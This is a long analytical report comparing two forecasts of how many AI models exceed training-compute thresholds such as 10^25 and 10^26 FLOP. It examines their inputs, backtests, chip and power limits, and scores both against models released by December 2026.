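Kumar and Manning checked the method by applying it to 2020–2023 and comparing the results with the models in the database. This is weak evidence that it can predict future counts, because they had set its inputs using data from 2017–2023, which includes the test years. For example, they chose the upper limit for L to accommodate GPT-3's 46% share in 2020, and they had the 15% share in 2022 in mind when they set the lower limit.

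Several of the comparisons are also too easy because the correct count is zero. No known model had used more than 10^25 FLOP before 2023, or more than 10^26 before 2025, so almost any reasonable method would get them right.

A proper backtest would use only the data available at the time. At the end of 2020, the latest value of L was 0.46, which implies 5 models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest run. The actual 2022 value implies 15. A forecaster using the 2020 value would have predicted a third as many near-frontier models for 2022, even with a perfect forecast of total compute. A wide range for L could have included the 2022 value, but before 2022 there was much less reason to extend the range down to 0.05.

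### Whose compute grows at 4.1× a year

Dean's 3.4× is the annual growth rate of a single leading AI company's compute. In the same forecast, the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.25× a year and the leading company's share of it grows about 1.5× a year, which multiply to 3.4×. Kumar and Manning applied the 3.4× rate to AI compute as a whole. If they had used 2.25× with the same weights, total compute would have grown 3.3× a year, and the formula would have given about 140 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

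The world's stock of AI compute has since grown faster than 2.25× a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it roughly tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents sold (one H100-equivalent has the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip). About 16 million of these were probably in operation by the end of the year. Dean had projected 18 million for that date, so the forecast of the stock was about right. At 3× growth a year, the formula gives about 130 models, because it then gives no weight to the historical 6.3×.

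OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, close to Kumar and Manning's 4.1×. More recent figures cover only spending. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Computing power should grow somewhat faster than spending, because chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance.

The leading developers' growth may be the better guide for forecasting large runs, because they train most of the largest models. But they can't outgrow the rest of the industry forever. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading labs start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Growth of 4.1× a year through 2028 is therefore possible for the leaders, but extending it into the 2030s would require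 the world's supply of chips to grow much faster.

### How much compute goes into released models

The training share is the weakest input. Kumar and Manning adapted it from Dean's breakdown for a leading AI company, which Dean calls a best guess and not an informed forecast:

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
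| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Automating research | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The late shift from training runs to experiments reflects the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI systems take over much of the research and need compute to test their ideas. A forecaster who doesn't expect that has little reason to adopt the 2027 column.

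For comparison, Kumar and Manning also used shares from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI investment and its economic effects. GATE assigns 90% to training in 2024 and 2025 and 70% from 2026 to 2028. Kumar and Manning suggest that these shares may be higher partly because GATE includes experiments. In company accounts, "training" often has this broader meaning. For example, Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, and treats the figure as research and development compute. That would be about 60% of Anthropic's reported $6.8 billion cloud bill, but we can't tell from it how much went to the final runs behind released models.

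The best evidence suggests that final runs take a much smaller share of total compute than either assumption. Denain and Wu's figure of about 10% for OpenAI in 2024 is a share of research and development compute alone, which cost $5 billion. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on cloud compute that year, so final runs took about 7% of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that only about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development in 2025. If final runs still took about a tenth of that half, their share of the total was about 5%. At MiniMax's higher ratio of 22.6%, it would have been about 11%.

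Counting FLOP gives a similar answer for 2024. Dean estimated OpenAI's compute budget that year at 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, so a 40% share would be 10^27. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 together account for 4% to 10% of the budget, depending on the estimate for GPT-4.5. That share is too low because it leaves out o1, but o1 would have to be far larger than either model to bring the total close to 40%. Part of the difference is that Dean's category also includes unreleased models, such as attempts at the next generation.

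### Why the wrong share does little damage

If final runs take 5–10% of compute rather than 40%, the error largely cancels out of the forecast. Kumar and Manning calculate total AI compute for 2023 by dividing the compute used to train that year's models by 40%, the share they assume went into those models. This gives 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. For later years, they take 40% of the projected total, which undoes the division. Any other constant share would give the same number of models.

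The forecast depends on how the share changes. If the share halves, the formula gives about 4 fewer new models above 10^25 FLOP each year, since ln(2)/0.158 is 4.4. The fall from 40% to 30% removes about 2 a year. These effects are small because a change in total compute moves the largest run along the logarithmic scale while L stays the same.

The run with GATE's shares therefore exaggerates the effect of a higher share. It raises the share to 90% but, judging by its doubled count for 2024, keeps the total compute calculated from a 40% share. If 90% had also gone to training in 2023, total compute would have been less than half as large, and the later fall to 70% in GATE's shares would have lowered the forecast slightly. Also, about 23 of the 56 models this run adds to the 2028 total come from 2024 alone, when the size of the largest training run was fixed.

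The forecast's total is small compared with what the world's chips could supply. The chips operating in 2025 averaged about 10 million H100-equivalents over the year, enough to supply about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP at 40% utilization. The forecast assigns 2% of that, 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP, to all the models released in 2025. Its implied total for all AI compute, 5.7 × 10^27 FLOP, is about half of what OpenAI's chips alone could have supplied that year. In this method, "total compute" is scaled up from the compute in the notable models data and does not measure physical capacity.

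### What OpenAI's chips could train

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and Epoch AI converted this to a chip count using the power each Nvidia chip model requires and the mix of models Nvidia was selling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a separate estimate of 1.64 million, based on OpenAI's cloud spending. Neither estimate includes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could raise the total by up to about 25%.

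At the H100's 16-bit speed and 40% utilization, a year of OpenAI's capacity comes to

(1.74 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.16 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP

GPT-6 Astra, at 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, would use about 4% of this compute. If OpenAI trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic, the same chips could perform twice as many operations, so Astra's share would be about 2%.

Epoch AI counts one GB200, a chip of the generation OpenAI used for Astra, as 2.53 H100-equivalents. By that measure, the roughly 100,000 chips used for the run are about 15% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. At 40% utilization, they would finish Astra in about 109 days. A run can therefore occupy a large cluster for months and still use only a few percent of a year's capacity. The chip count is consistent with the estimate of Astra's compute, but it isn't independent support because the estimate may rest on the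 same count.

The same calculation for the five developers that Epoch AI covers gives the following capacities:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | FLOP per year | Runs the size of Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 2.2 × 10^28 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 2.0 × 10^28 | 21 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 1.5 × 10^28 | 16 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 1.2 × 10^28 | 13 |
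| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 7.7 × 10^27 | 8 |
| Total | 6.13 million | 7.6 × 10^28 | 81 |

The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because Epoch AI had to estimate how Google and Meta divide their chips among frontier AI, advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. The figure for Anthropic is based largely on a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's power capacity.

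### Total compute as a limit on the number of runs

These five developers had enough capacity for about 81 runs of Astra's size a year, more than any of them would plausibly attempt, because serving customers and running experiments take priority. If OpenAI divided its end-of-2025 capacity as it seems to have done before, half would go to inference and about a tenth of the rest to final training runs. Those runs would get 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP a year, enough for one of Astra's size.

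Those other uses can rule out a run that the chips could easily complete. Josh You said in Transformer's article that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025, which "would be pretty irresponsible." By the end of that year, the 200,000 H100s he gave as a minimum would have been only about 11% of OpenAI's capacity. Astra, which used nearly 10^27 FLOP, followed nine months later.

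But more capacity doesn't necessarily lead to larger training runs or more of them. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI was spending more on research and development compute overall.

The physical limit is also unlikely to matter much for Kumar and Manning's forecast. If the world's operating stock of chips keeps growing 2.5× a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it could supply about 2 × 10^30 FLOP in 2028, again at 40% utilization. The forecast requires 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP for that year's released models, which is 6% of this supply, up from 2% in 2025. Tripling the share is physically possible, but developers would have to consider final runs a better use of chips than they do now.

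Total compute therefore gives only a loose upper limit on the number of large runs. Within that limit, the number depends on how many developers can assemble a large cluster and how often each wants a new base model. L combines both factors, so it strongly influences the forecast, and a better estimate of the world's chips would do little to narrow the interval from 103 to 306.

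## Forecasting the count from the largest run and the number of models

Kumar and Manning start with total compute and divide it among models. A forecaster can instead estimate the largest run and the number of other models, then assume how much less compute each of those models uses than the largest. Epoch AI published a forecast of this kind in May 2025. Its median scenario has around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

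The method first estimates the size of the largest run from investment in hardware, the hardware's performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then estimates the number of models above any compute level from that size, the historical distribution of compute, the number of near-frontier models and the total number of notable models per year.

### The size of the largest run

Investment here means the purchase price of the whole cluster, including chips, servers, switches and cables. This is much more than the cost of a single run, because the developer can use the cluster for other work afterwards. The calculation is the hardware method from the section on collecting data, with the number of chips worked out from a budget:

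largest run = (investment / price per chip) × peak speed × utilization × run length

For the start of 2025, Epoch AI assumes about $3 billion of hardware. An H100 costs $24,000 to $48,000 with its share of the servers and networking, utilization is 20–60%, and the run lasts 100 days. With the middle of each range and the H100's 16-bit speed, this gives

($3 × 10^9 / $36,000) × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP

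on about 83,000 chips. The most expensive chips at 20% utilization give 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the cheapest at 60%, running in 8-bit arithmetic, give 1.3 × 10^27.

These chip prices and speeds are for July 2023, and the method assumes that performance per dollar improves by 1.3× a year. A year and a half of improvement raises the central estimate to 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the 4.6 × 10^26 estimated for Grok 3. The two figures agree partly because Epoch AI chose the $3 billion to match the leading clusters of the time and the 100 days to match runs such as Grok 3.

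In the median scenario, run length grows by 13% a year and investment by about 3×. Epoch AI didn't measure the growth in investment directly. It took the trend in training compute, 4.6× a year, and divided out the growth in the other two inputs:

4.6 / (1.3 × 1.13) ≈ 3.1

Multiplying the three inputs therefore just reproduces the compute trend. Splitting compute into these inputs is more useful for asking what would happen if one of them changed, for example if investors lost interest.

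However, the published figures are not quite consistent. If $3 billion tripled every year, it would pass $200 billion before the end of 2028 and reach about $730 billion by the start of 2030. The median scenario has $200 billion in 2030, which requires growth of only 2.3× a year. With the other two inputs, the largest run then grows by 3.4× a year and reaches 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP at the start of 2030, while growth of 4.6× a year would give 8.7 × 10^29. The scenario's results also fit the slower rate better. Its first run above 10^28 FLOP comes in 2028, but if the largest run grew 4.6× a year from Grok 3, it would pass that level in early 2027.

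In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) reach the same $200 billion from different data. They collected details of about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the hardware cost of the leading ones had grown 1.9× a year since 2019. The most expensive in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, at $7 billion for 200,000 chips. Extending the trend from there gives about $200 billion in June 2030.

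But that is the price of the largest machine, and a training run may need only part of the machine. Pilz and colleagues also found that the largest company-owned systems had consistently offered about ten times the performance that the largest runs required. If that ratio held and the largest machine in 2030 cost $200 billion, the largest run would need only about $20 billion of hardware. Grok 3 came much closer to using a whole machine, since it used about half as many chips as Colossus had in March 2025. So far, the largest machines have grown at least as fast as forecast. With the median inputs, cluster performance grows by 3.0× a year, and Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year.

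### From the largest run to a count

Next, the method places the year's other models below the largest run, using the histogram of past models described in the section on concentration. The forecaster chooses how many models should be near-frontier, and the method adjusts the top of the histogram to match. Suppose the histogram puts 5% of models within a factor of ten of the largest run, but the forecaster expects 8 of the year's 80 notable models to be that close. The method then raises the top share to 10% and lowers the share of the remaining models from 95% to 90%. The total number of models and the size of the largest run stay the same.

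Finally, the method draws 80 models at random from the reshaped distribution, counts those above the given level, and adds them to the count from earlier years. If the largest run is 10^27 FLOP, a level of 10^26 is a tenth of it, and the count rises by about 8 that year. If the largest run is 10^28 FLOP, the same level is a hundredth of it, so the count also includes all the models between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP.

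The number of notable models per year comes from the database and includes only base models with a known compute figure. It has grown 18% a year since 2010, which gives 61 models in 2025 and 140 in 2030. The median scenario lists 162 for 2030, which is higher by about one year of growth, so the two figures may refer to the start and end of the year.

Leaving out models with unknown compute matters more in the short term. There were 70 notable base models in 2023, of which 44 had a compute figure. The total number of notable base models has grown more slowly than the number with a compute figure, at 12% a year, and Epoch AI projects 88 in 2025 and 155 in 2030. Including the models with unknown compute would therefore add 44% to the total in 2025 but only 11% in 2030.

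That convergence assumes the share of models with known compute rises from 69% to 90%. Our World in Data notes that many of the newest leading models have no compute figure, so the share has more likely been falling. If this continues, a forecast of models with known compute could be too high even if the forecast of actual training runs is right.

### Three scenarios

Epoch AI varies three of the inputs together to produce conservative, median and aggressive scenarios. This table gives their values for 2030. The sizes of the largest runs are for the start of the year and are calculated for this report from the inputs.

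| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Largest run (FLOP) | 2.9 × 10^28 | 1.9 × 10^29 | 9.6 × 10^29 |
| Near-frontier models | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Notable models per year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building, but AI progress disappoints and investment levels off. Only one or two developers keep training at the largest scale. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many developers stay close to the leader.

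The number of notable models per year differs so much between scenarios because several trends fit the historical data. In the conservative scenario, the yearly count rises by three or four models each year. This linear trend fits the counts from 2010 to 2024 better than exponential growth does, with a Bayesian information criterion of 59 against 71, where lower is better. Epoch AI still chose exponential growth for its median, because it fits better when the data start in 2000 and because AI publications have grown exponentially. The aggressive scenario assumes that late reporting explains the entire decline in the yearly count since 2021, and extends the earlier growth of 25% a year.

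The aggressive scenario's figure of 56 near-frontier models rests on weaker evidence. It is 18% of the scenario's notable models, a share Epoch AI chose mainly to make the results match an earlier staff forecast. In that forecast, from July 2024, the staff's 90th-percentile estimates averaged 25 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026. The results of a second staff survey, of 13 people in March 2025, were roughly in line with the scenarios on investment and near-frontier models. Epoch AI used both surveys to design the scenarios, so the surveys don't independently support them.

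Epoch AI doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios. It notes that low investment and high concentration don't necessarily go together, and that it combined them to find the lowest plausible count. The shaded bands on its charts are 80% intervals, but they reflect uncertainty only in performance per dollar, run length and the shape of the distribution, so the median scenario's band understates the full uncertainty.

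### Which inputs matter most

Epoch AI varied each input from its lowest to its highest value, held the others constant, and recorded the change in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. At first, the number of near-frontier models matters most. The largest run of 2025 was below 10^27, so every model above 10^26 was near-frontier by definition. By 2030 this input hardly matters, because the frontier is far above 10^26 in all three scenarios and most models above 10^26 are well below the frontier.

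The count depends throughout on the total number of models and on the shape of the distribution, which can change the count by up to a factor of two. The total matters more as the frontier moves up, because a growing share of each year's models passes the level. In the limit, every new notable model passes it, and the yearly count equals the total.

Investment has a smaller effect, even though it varies more than any other input. The report estimates that investment in 2030 is uncertain by a factor of about 300, but the scenarios range only from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of 33. Run length and performance per dollar have the least effect, with uncertainties of a factor of 3 to 10.

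This ranking applies only to 10^26 FLOP. The count above a level close to the frontier depends much more on investment, because with less investment even the largest run may not reach that level. No model passes 10^28 FLOP before 2029 in the conservative scenario, while the first does so in 2027 in the aggressive one. If a regulator set a threshold of 10^28 FLOP, investment could determine whether the rule applied to anyone in its first two years.

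### Checking the scenarios against the power supply

The method sets the size of the largest run but includes no check on whether the world could supply enough compute for all the others. Epoch AI therefore added up the FLOP of every model in each scenario, calculated how many of the best available chips would have to run all year to perform them, and converted that number of chips into electrical power.

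Early versions of the median and aggressive scenarios needed too much power in 2030, so Epoch AI cut the investment in the largest run in both. It halved the aggressive figure, which had been about $2 trillion, and lowered the median figure from roughly $300 billion to its present $200 billion. The cut to the median makes little difference to the counts because it reduces the largest run by a third, which is about four months of growth at 3.4× a year.

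After the cuts, training takes about 50 gigawatts (GW) in the median scenario and 700 GW in the aggressive one. Epoch AI expected the world to have around 100 GW of power capacity for AI by 2030. The study behind that figure, which Epoch AI later published with EPRI, an energy research institute, found that more than 100 GW was plausible. The aggressive scenario would need up to $13 trillion of hardware and about as much power as the highest published forecast of total demand, with almost none left for serving customers or running experiments. Epoch AI calls the aggressive scenario "plausible but unlikely."

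The median scenario also needs a large share of the power for training, with half of the 100 GW going to the final runs of notable models. According to the study with EPRI, training, experiments and inference (running finished models) each used about a third of AI's power in 2025. If the final runs of notable models took 10% of total compute, the upper end of the previous section's estimate for OpenAI, they would have only 10 GW.

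But 50 GW may be too high. Pilz and colleagues estimate that a $200 billion machine would draw 9 GW in 2030. If run length grows 13% a year, the largest run would last about six months by then, so it would average 4.5 GW over the year. All models together use about five times as much compute as the largest run, which gives about 23 GW. To fit the scenario into 10 GW, every run would have to be between two and five times smaller, depending on which power figure is right. At 3.4× growth a year, runs would then reach a given size roughly 8 to 16 months later.

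### The backtests

Epoch AI also tested the method on past data. It fitted the trends to models released up to the end of 2022 and predicted how many new models would exceed each of four high compute levels in 2024. The predictions were off by 5 models on average. With data only up to the end of 2019, before GPT-3, the average error was 8.5 models.

This is a fairer test than Kumar and Manning's check on 2020–2023, because the forecasts used only data from before the cutoff. But Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has only 14 models from 2024 with estimates above 10^25 FLOP, so an average error of 5 would be more than a third of the count at that level. The errors are also for a single year's new models, so they would add up in the forecast's cumulative totals if they stayed in the same direction for several years.

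Both backtests predict the same year, 2024, so they are closer to one test than two. The data for 2024 were also incomplete, which would make an accurate forecast look too high. The backtests extended the trend in training compute directly instead of deriving it from hardware investment, so they provide some support for projecting model counts from past trends but don't test the investment scenarios.

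### The two forecasts on the same dates

Both forecasts seem to predict about 80 models above 10^26 FLOP in 2028, but the dates are a year apart. Epoch AI's 80 is for the start of the year, and Kumar and Manning's 81 is for the end. Their year-end figures have to move to the start of the following year before the two can be compared:

| Start of year | Epoch AI, median | Kumar and Manning, median |
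|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 8 (formula) |
| 2027 | 30 | 25 (formula) |
| 2028 | 80 | 47 |
| 2029 | about 140 (interpolated) | 81 |
| 2030 | 235 | about 120 (extended by formula) |

The entries marked "formula" come from the count formula with k = 1 and L = 0.158, values that closely reproduce Kumar and Manning's published medians. The forecasts start close together, but by 2030 Epoch AI's is about twice Kumar and Manning's. Their ranges still overlap. For the start of 2029, the interpolated figure of 140 is just inside the upper end of Kumar and Manning's 90% interval of 45 to 148.

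### Why they diverge

Most of the gap between the two totals at the start of 2028 develops during 2027, when Epoch AI's total rises by about 50 models and Kumar and Manning's by about 24.

The size of the largest run explains only a little of the difference between the two forecasts. Kumar and Manning's largest run of 2027 is about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP, and Epoch AI's can't be much above 10^28, since the median scenario first passes that level in 2028. Raising Kumar and Manning's largest run to 10^28 would add about 5 models.

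The number of near-frontier models has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's growth rate of 11% a year gives about 8 models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2027, whereas Kumar and Manning's L = 0.158 gives about 15. About 42 of Epoch AI's 50 new models must therefore be more than a factor of ten below the largest run, compared with about 10 of Kumar and Manning's 24.

The difference comes mainly from how many models each method puts in the lower classes. Kumar and Manning's gradient near 1 puts about the same number of models in every order of magnitude, while most of the models in Epoch AI's histogram are well below the frontier. The gap keeps widening because Epoch AI's total grows by 18% a year, while the number of models per order of magnitude in Kumar and Manning's forecast stays constant as long as L does. When Kumar and Manning set k between 0.5 and 0.7, which puts more models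 in the lower classes, they forecast 113 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 instead of 81.

Data from 2023 suggest a figure between the two. Of that year's 44 new notable base models with known compute, 11 were within 1.7 orders of magnitude of Gemini Ultra and 25 were within 2.7, so about a third were within two. In 2027, when the level would be about two orders below the frontier, Epoch AI expects 50 new models above it, more than half of the 85 to 99 notable models it forecasts for that year. If the share were a third, as in 2023, the year would add about 30 models, and the total at the start of 2028 would be around 60. One year's distribution is weak evidence for adjusting a forecast, especially when the distribution varies so much from year to year, but 60 is a reasonable central figure for anyone with no reason to prefer either method.

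### Choosing between the methods

Epoch AI's method is better for estimating when the first model will pass a level, because it calculates the largest run directly. Forecasters can also easily replace an outdated trend with a recent observation. In December 2026, for example, they can start from GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP and choose a new growth rate. In Kumar and Manning's method, the largest run depends on both total compute and L, so forecasters have to adjust one of them to match a known run.

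Epoch AI's histogram is also the safer guide for levels between one and three orders of magnitude below the frontier, because it reflects where past models fell. Kumar and Manning's method can do better at these levels if the forecaster lowers k to about 0.8.

Kumar and Manning's method is more useful for questions about the supply of compute, such as how export controls or a chip shortage would affect the number of large runs. The compute used by its models always adds up to the projected total, so cutting the total directly changes the count. Answering the same question with Epoch AI's method requires choosing new values for investment and the number of models, then repeating the power check. Kumar and Manning's forecast is also easy to reproduce by hand using the count formula, which helps when judging someone else's numbers.

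Neither method can independently predict the number of near-frontier models. Epoch AI's method takes that number as an input, and in Kumar and Manning's method, the choice of L almost entirely determines it.

Both methods are also weak at levels more than three orders of magnitude below the frontier. Epoch AI's yearly count cannot exceed the number of notable models, but the full number of models at such levels could easily be four times higher. Kumar and Manning's method has no such ceiling, but its results there depend heavily on k, which is hardest to measure for small models. At those levels, a direct search of model-sharing sites, like the one by Rahman and colleagues, is a better starting point than either forecast.

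## Checking the forecasts against the models released by December 2026

Kumar and Manning published their forecast in April 2025 and Epoch AI published its own in May, so both can be compared with about a year and a half of releases. The largest training run has grown much more slowly than Epoch AI's trend implied. Kumar and Manning's forecast of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP looks about right. The known count above 10^26 FLOP is far below both forecasts, but many of the newest large models have no compute figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the forecasts were too high.

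### How to score a count

A forecast should be checked against a count for the same date, because Kumar and Manning's totals are for the end of each year and Epoch AI's are for the start. Models should also be counted by when they were released, not when the database added them. Kumar and Manning compared their estimate of 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 with the 24 that Epoch AI had found. But they cite an announcement from April 2025 that six new models in two months had brought the total to 30, so the 24 probably dates from February 2025. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 21 models released in 2023 and 2024. The forecast's interval of 18 to 27 includes both 21 and 24, but the difference would matter if the count were near the edge of the interval.

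Both forecasts count released models that each have their own training run. The mid-2025 list of 33 models includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch AI described as still in training, so only 32 had been released. Regulators may count more models than either forecast does. Epoch AI cites guidelines for the EU's AI Act that treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Post-training is growing so quickly that some variants could exceed that threshold.

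The version of the database matters because Epoch AI updates the download file every day. A copy from early December 2026 may lack some models from late November. In September 2026, a summary on Epoch AI's website still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. By December 2, Our World in Data listed GPT-6 Astra first.

The newer 1% cost rule for notable models could also start to affect the count. A run of 10^25 FLOP is 1.1% of Astra's estimated compute, so a new model just above that level could fail the cost test if its chips were slightly cheaper to use than Astra's.

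Because so many compute figures are missing, a score should give three counts. The lowest includes only models with firm estimates above the level, meaning estimates that Epoch AI labels high-precision or low-precision. The middle count adds models that are above the level according to speculative evidence. The highest also adds large models that have no compute figure but might be above the level. A forecast was too high if the highest count is below its interval, and too low if the lowest count is above it. Otherwise, the data can't rule the forecast out.

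### The counts in December 2026

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's page on models above 10^25 FLOP still showed the list from mid-2025. Two larger runs were estimated after that list, Grok 4 in July 2025 and Astra in September 2026. The counts in this table add these two to the 32 released models, with both new estimates taken as firm.

| Date and level | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI | Firm | With speculative | With possible models |
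|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, above 10^25 | 45 [32–64] | | 23 | 33 | 55 or more |
| End of 2025, above 10^26 | 7 [3–11] | 10 | 2 | 3 | 11 or more |
| End of 2026, above 10^25 | 77 [51–119] | | 24 | 34 | 56 or more |
| End of 2026, above 10^26 | 24 [12–38] | 30 (scenarios 10–80) | 3 | 4 | 12 or more |
| End of 2026, above 10^27 | 2 [0–5] | | 0 | 0 | unknown |

The three firm entries above 10^26 FLOP are Grok 3, Grok 4 and Astra. If Grok 4 turned out to be Grok 3 with further training, there would be only two. The speculative entry is Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The last column adds the eight models that Epoch AI listed without a compute figure, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Veo 3.

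All of these counts are minimums, because they leave out models from after mid-2025 other than Grok 4 and Astra. Our World in Data reports that the seven highest figures all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. That could be true even if only Astra and the two Groks had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, because the next models on the mid-2025 list also come from those companies if the speculative Claude figures are left out. They are GPT-4.5, Behemoth, Gemini Ultra, and then GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. But if the database includes 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, all seven must be larger than that, so at least eight models have estimates above 10^26.

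Anyone with the download file can replace these minimums with exact counts by keeping models released by the chosen date with compute above the level, removing entries that share a base model, and counting the rest by confidence label. The highest count also requires a separate search for large models with no compute figure.

The list of models above a level can be revised even when the total stays the same. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning reported two models above 10^26. The mid-2025 list also has two, but one of them, Claude Opus 4, came out in May. So one of April's two models must have dropped below the level or off the list.

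Reports of sudden jumps need even more care. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) reported that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP had risen from 12 to more than 30 in under two weeks. Epoch AI had already counted 30 a year earlier, so 12 can't have been its full total. The most likely explanation is a change of method, such as including less certain estimates. The article also gives a growth rate of 44× a year for frontier compute since 2023. If compute had grown at that rate from Gemini Ultra, the largest run of May 2026 would have used about 4 × 10^29 FLOP, over five times what all the chips of the five leading developers could have performed in a year.

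### Scoring the counts

By the rule above, the data can't rule out any of Kumar and Manning's five predictions, but some look much better than others.

The forecast of 45 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025 looks about right. The count that includes speculative models had already reached 32, the bottom of the forecast interval, by the middle of the year. Eleven of those models came out in the first half of 2025. If developers released another eleven in the second half, the total at the end of the year was 43. The firm count of 23 is below the interval, but it leaves out nearly all the models released in the second half of the year.

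At the same pace, the total would reach 65 by the end of 2026, which is below the median of 77 but well inside the interval. The total would be below 51 only if developers had released fewer than 19 such models in the 18 months after mid-2025, or about six every half-year. Treating variants more strictly would lower these numbers slightly, since o1 and o3 may share a base model with GPT-4o.

The forecasts for 10^26 FLOP look less secure. The table has four models above that level. Kumar and Manning's lower limit for the end of 2026 is 12, which would require eight more, and Epoch AI's median would require 26 more. Even Epoch AI's conservative scenario, designed as a plausible extreme, has about 10 models by then.

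The chips to train that many models existed. If the five leading developers put 5–11% of their yearly capacity of 7.6 × 10^28 FLOP into final training runs, as OpenAI seems to have done, those runs used 3.8 to 8.4 × 10^27 FLOP in total. Astra used 9.4 × 10^26 of this. If the other runs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^26 FLOP and Astra's size, they averaged about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and the remaining compute was enough for 8 to 20 of them. Kumar and Manning forecast 17 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026, and Epoch AI forecast 20.

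But having enough chips doesn't mean the developers trained that many, and according to Sam McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below this level. If other developers also found ways to improve their models without larger runs, the true total by the end of 2026 could easily be in the teens. That would be below both medians but inside Kumar and Manning's interval. This estimate is based on indirect evidence, and a total of 24 wouldn't be surprising.

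Kumar and Manning predicted that 2025 would bring 14 near-frontier models, meaning models within one order of magnitude of the largest training run to date, with an interval of 7 to 25. Five models released that year have compute estimates in that range: Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Another five from the first half of the year have no estimate, and some of them are probably in the range too. Epoch AI's trend of 11% a year gives six or seven, which is closer than 14 to the five with estimates.

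These predictions are not independent tests. The totals are cumulative, so a model released in 2025 counts in both years' totals, and a model above 10^26 also counts in the total above 10^25. A year with unusually many or few releases would push several scores in the same direction.

### Scoring the largest run

The size of the largest run is easier to score because it depends on finding only one model. It is also a direct check on Epoch AI's method, which starts from that size. At 4.6× a year from Grok 3, the largest run would have reached

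(4.6 × 10^26) × 4.6^(19/12) ≈ 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP

by September 2026. The highest public estimate, for Astra, is 9.4 × 10^26, less than a fifth of that. The slower growth of 3.4× a year implied by the median scenario's investment figures gives 3.2 × 10^27, still more than three times too high.

An error in Astra's estimate is unlikely to explain the gap. At 40% utilization, 100,000 of the chips OpenAI used would take about 600 days to complete a run of 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or 300 days in 8-bit. OpenAI would have needed far more chips than the "more than 100,000" it described.

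The figure of more than 100,000 for Astra's hardware must refer to chips, as OpenAI's president said, although PC Gamer at one point writes "server racks". A rack of this type holds 72 chips, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million chips, with nearly as much computing power as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

Kumar and Manning's method fits the largest runs better. For 2025, its middle value is 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest known run that year was Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26. For 2026, its middle value is 1.5 × 10^27, about 1.6 times Astra's estimated compute. Astra's estimated compute is 0.10 of the forecast training total for that year, inside the method's range of 0.05 to 0.5 for the largest model's share. The method does better partly because that range is so wide that the largest 2026 run could be anywhere from 4.7 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^27.

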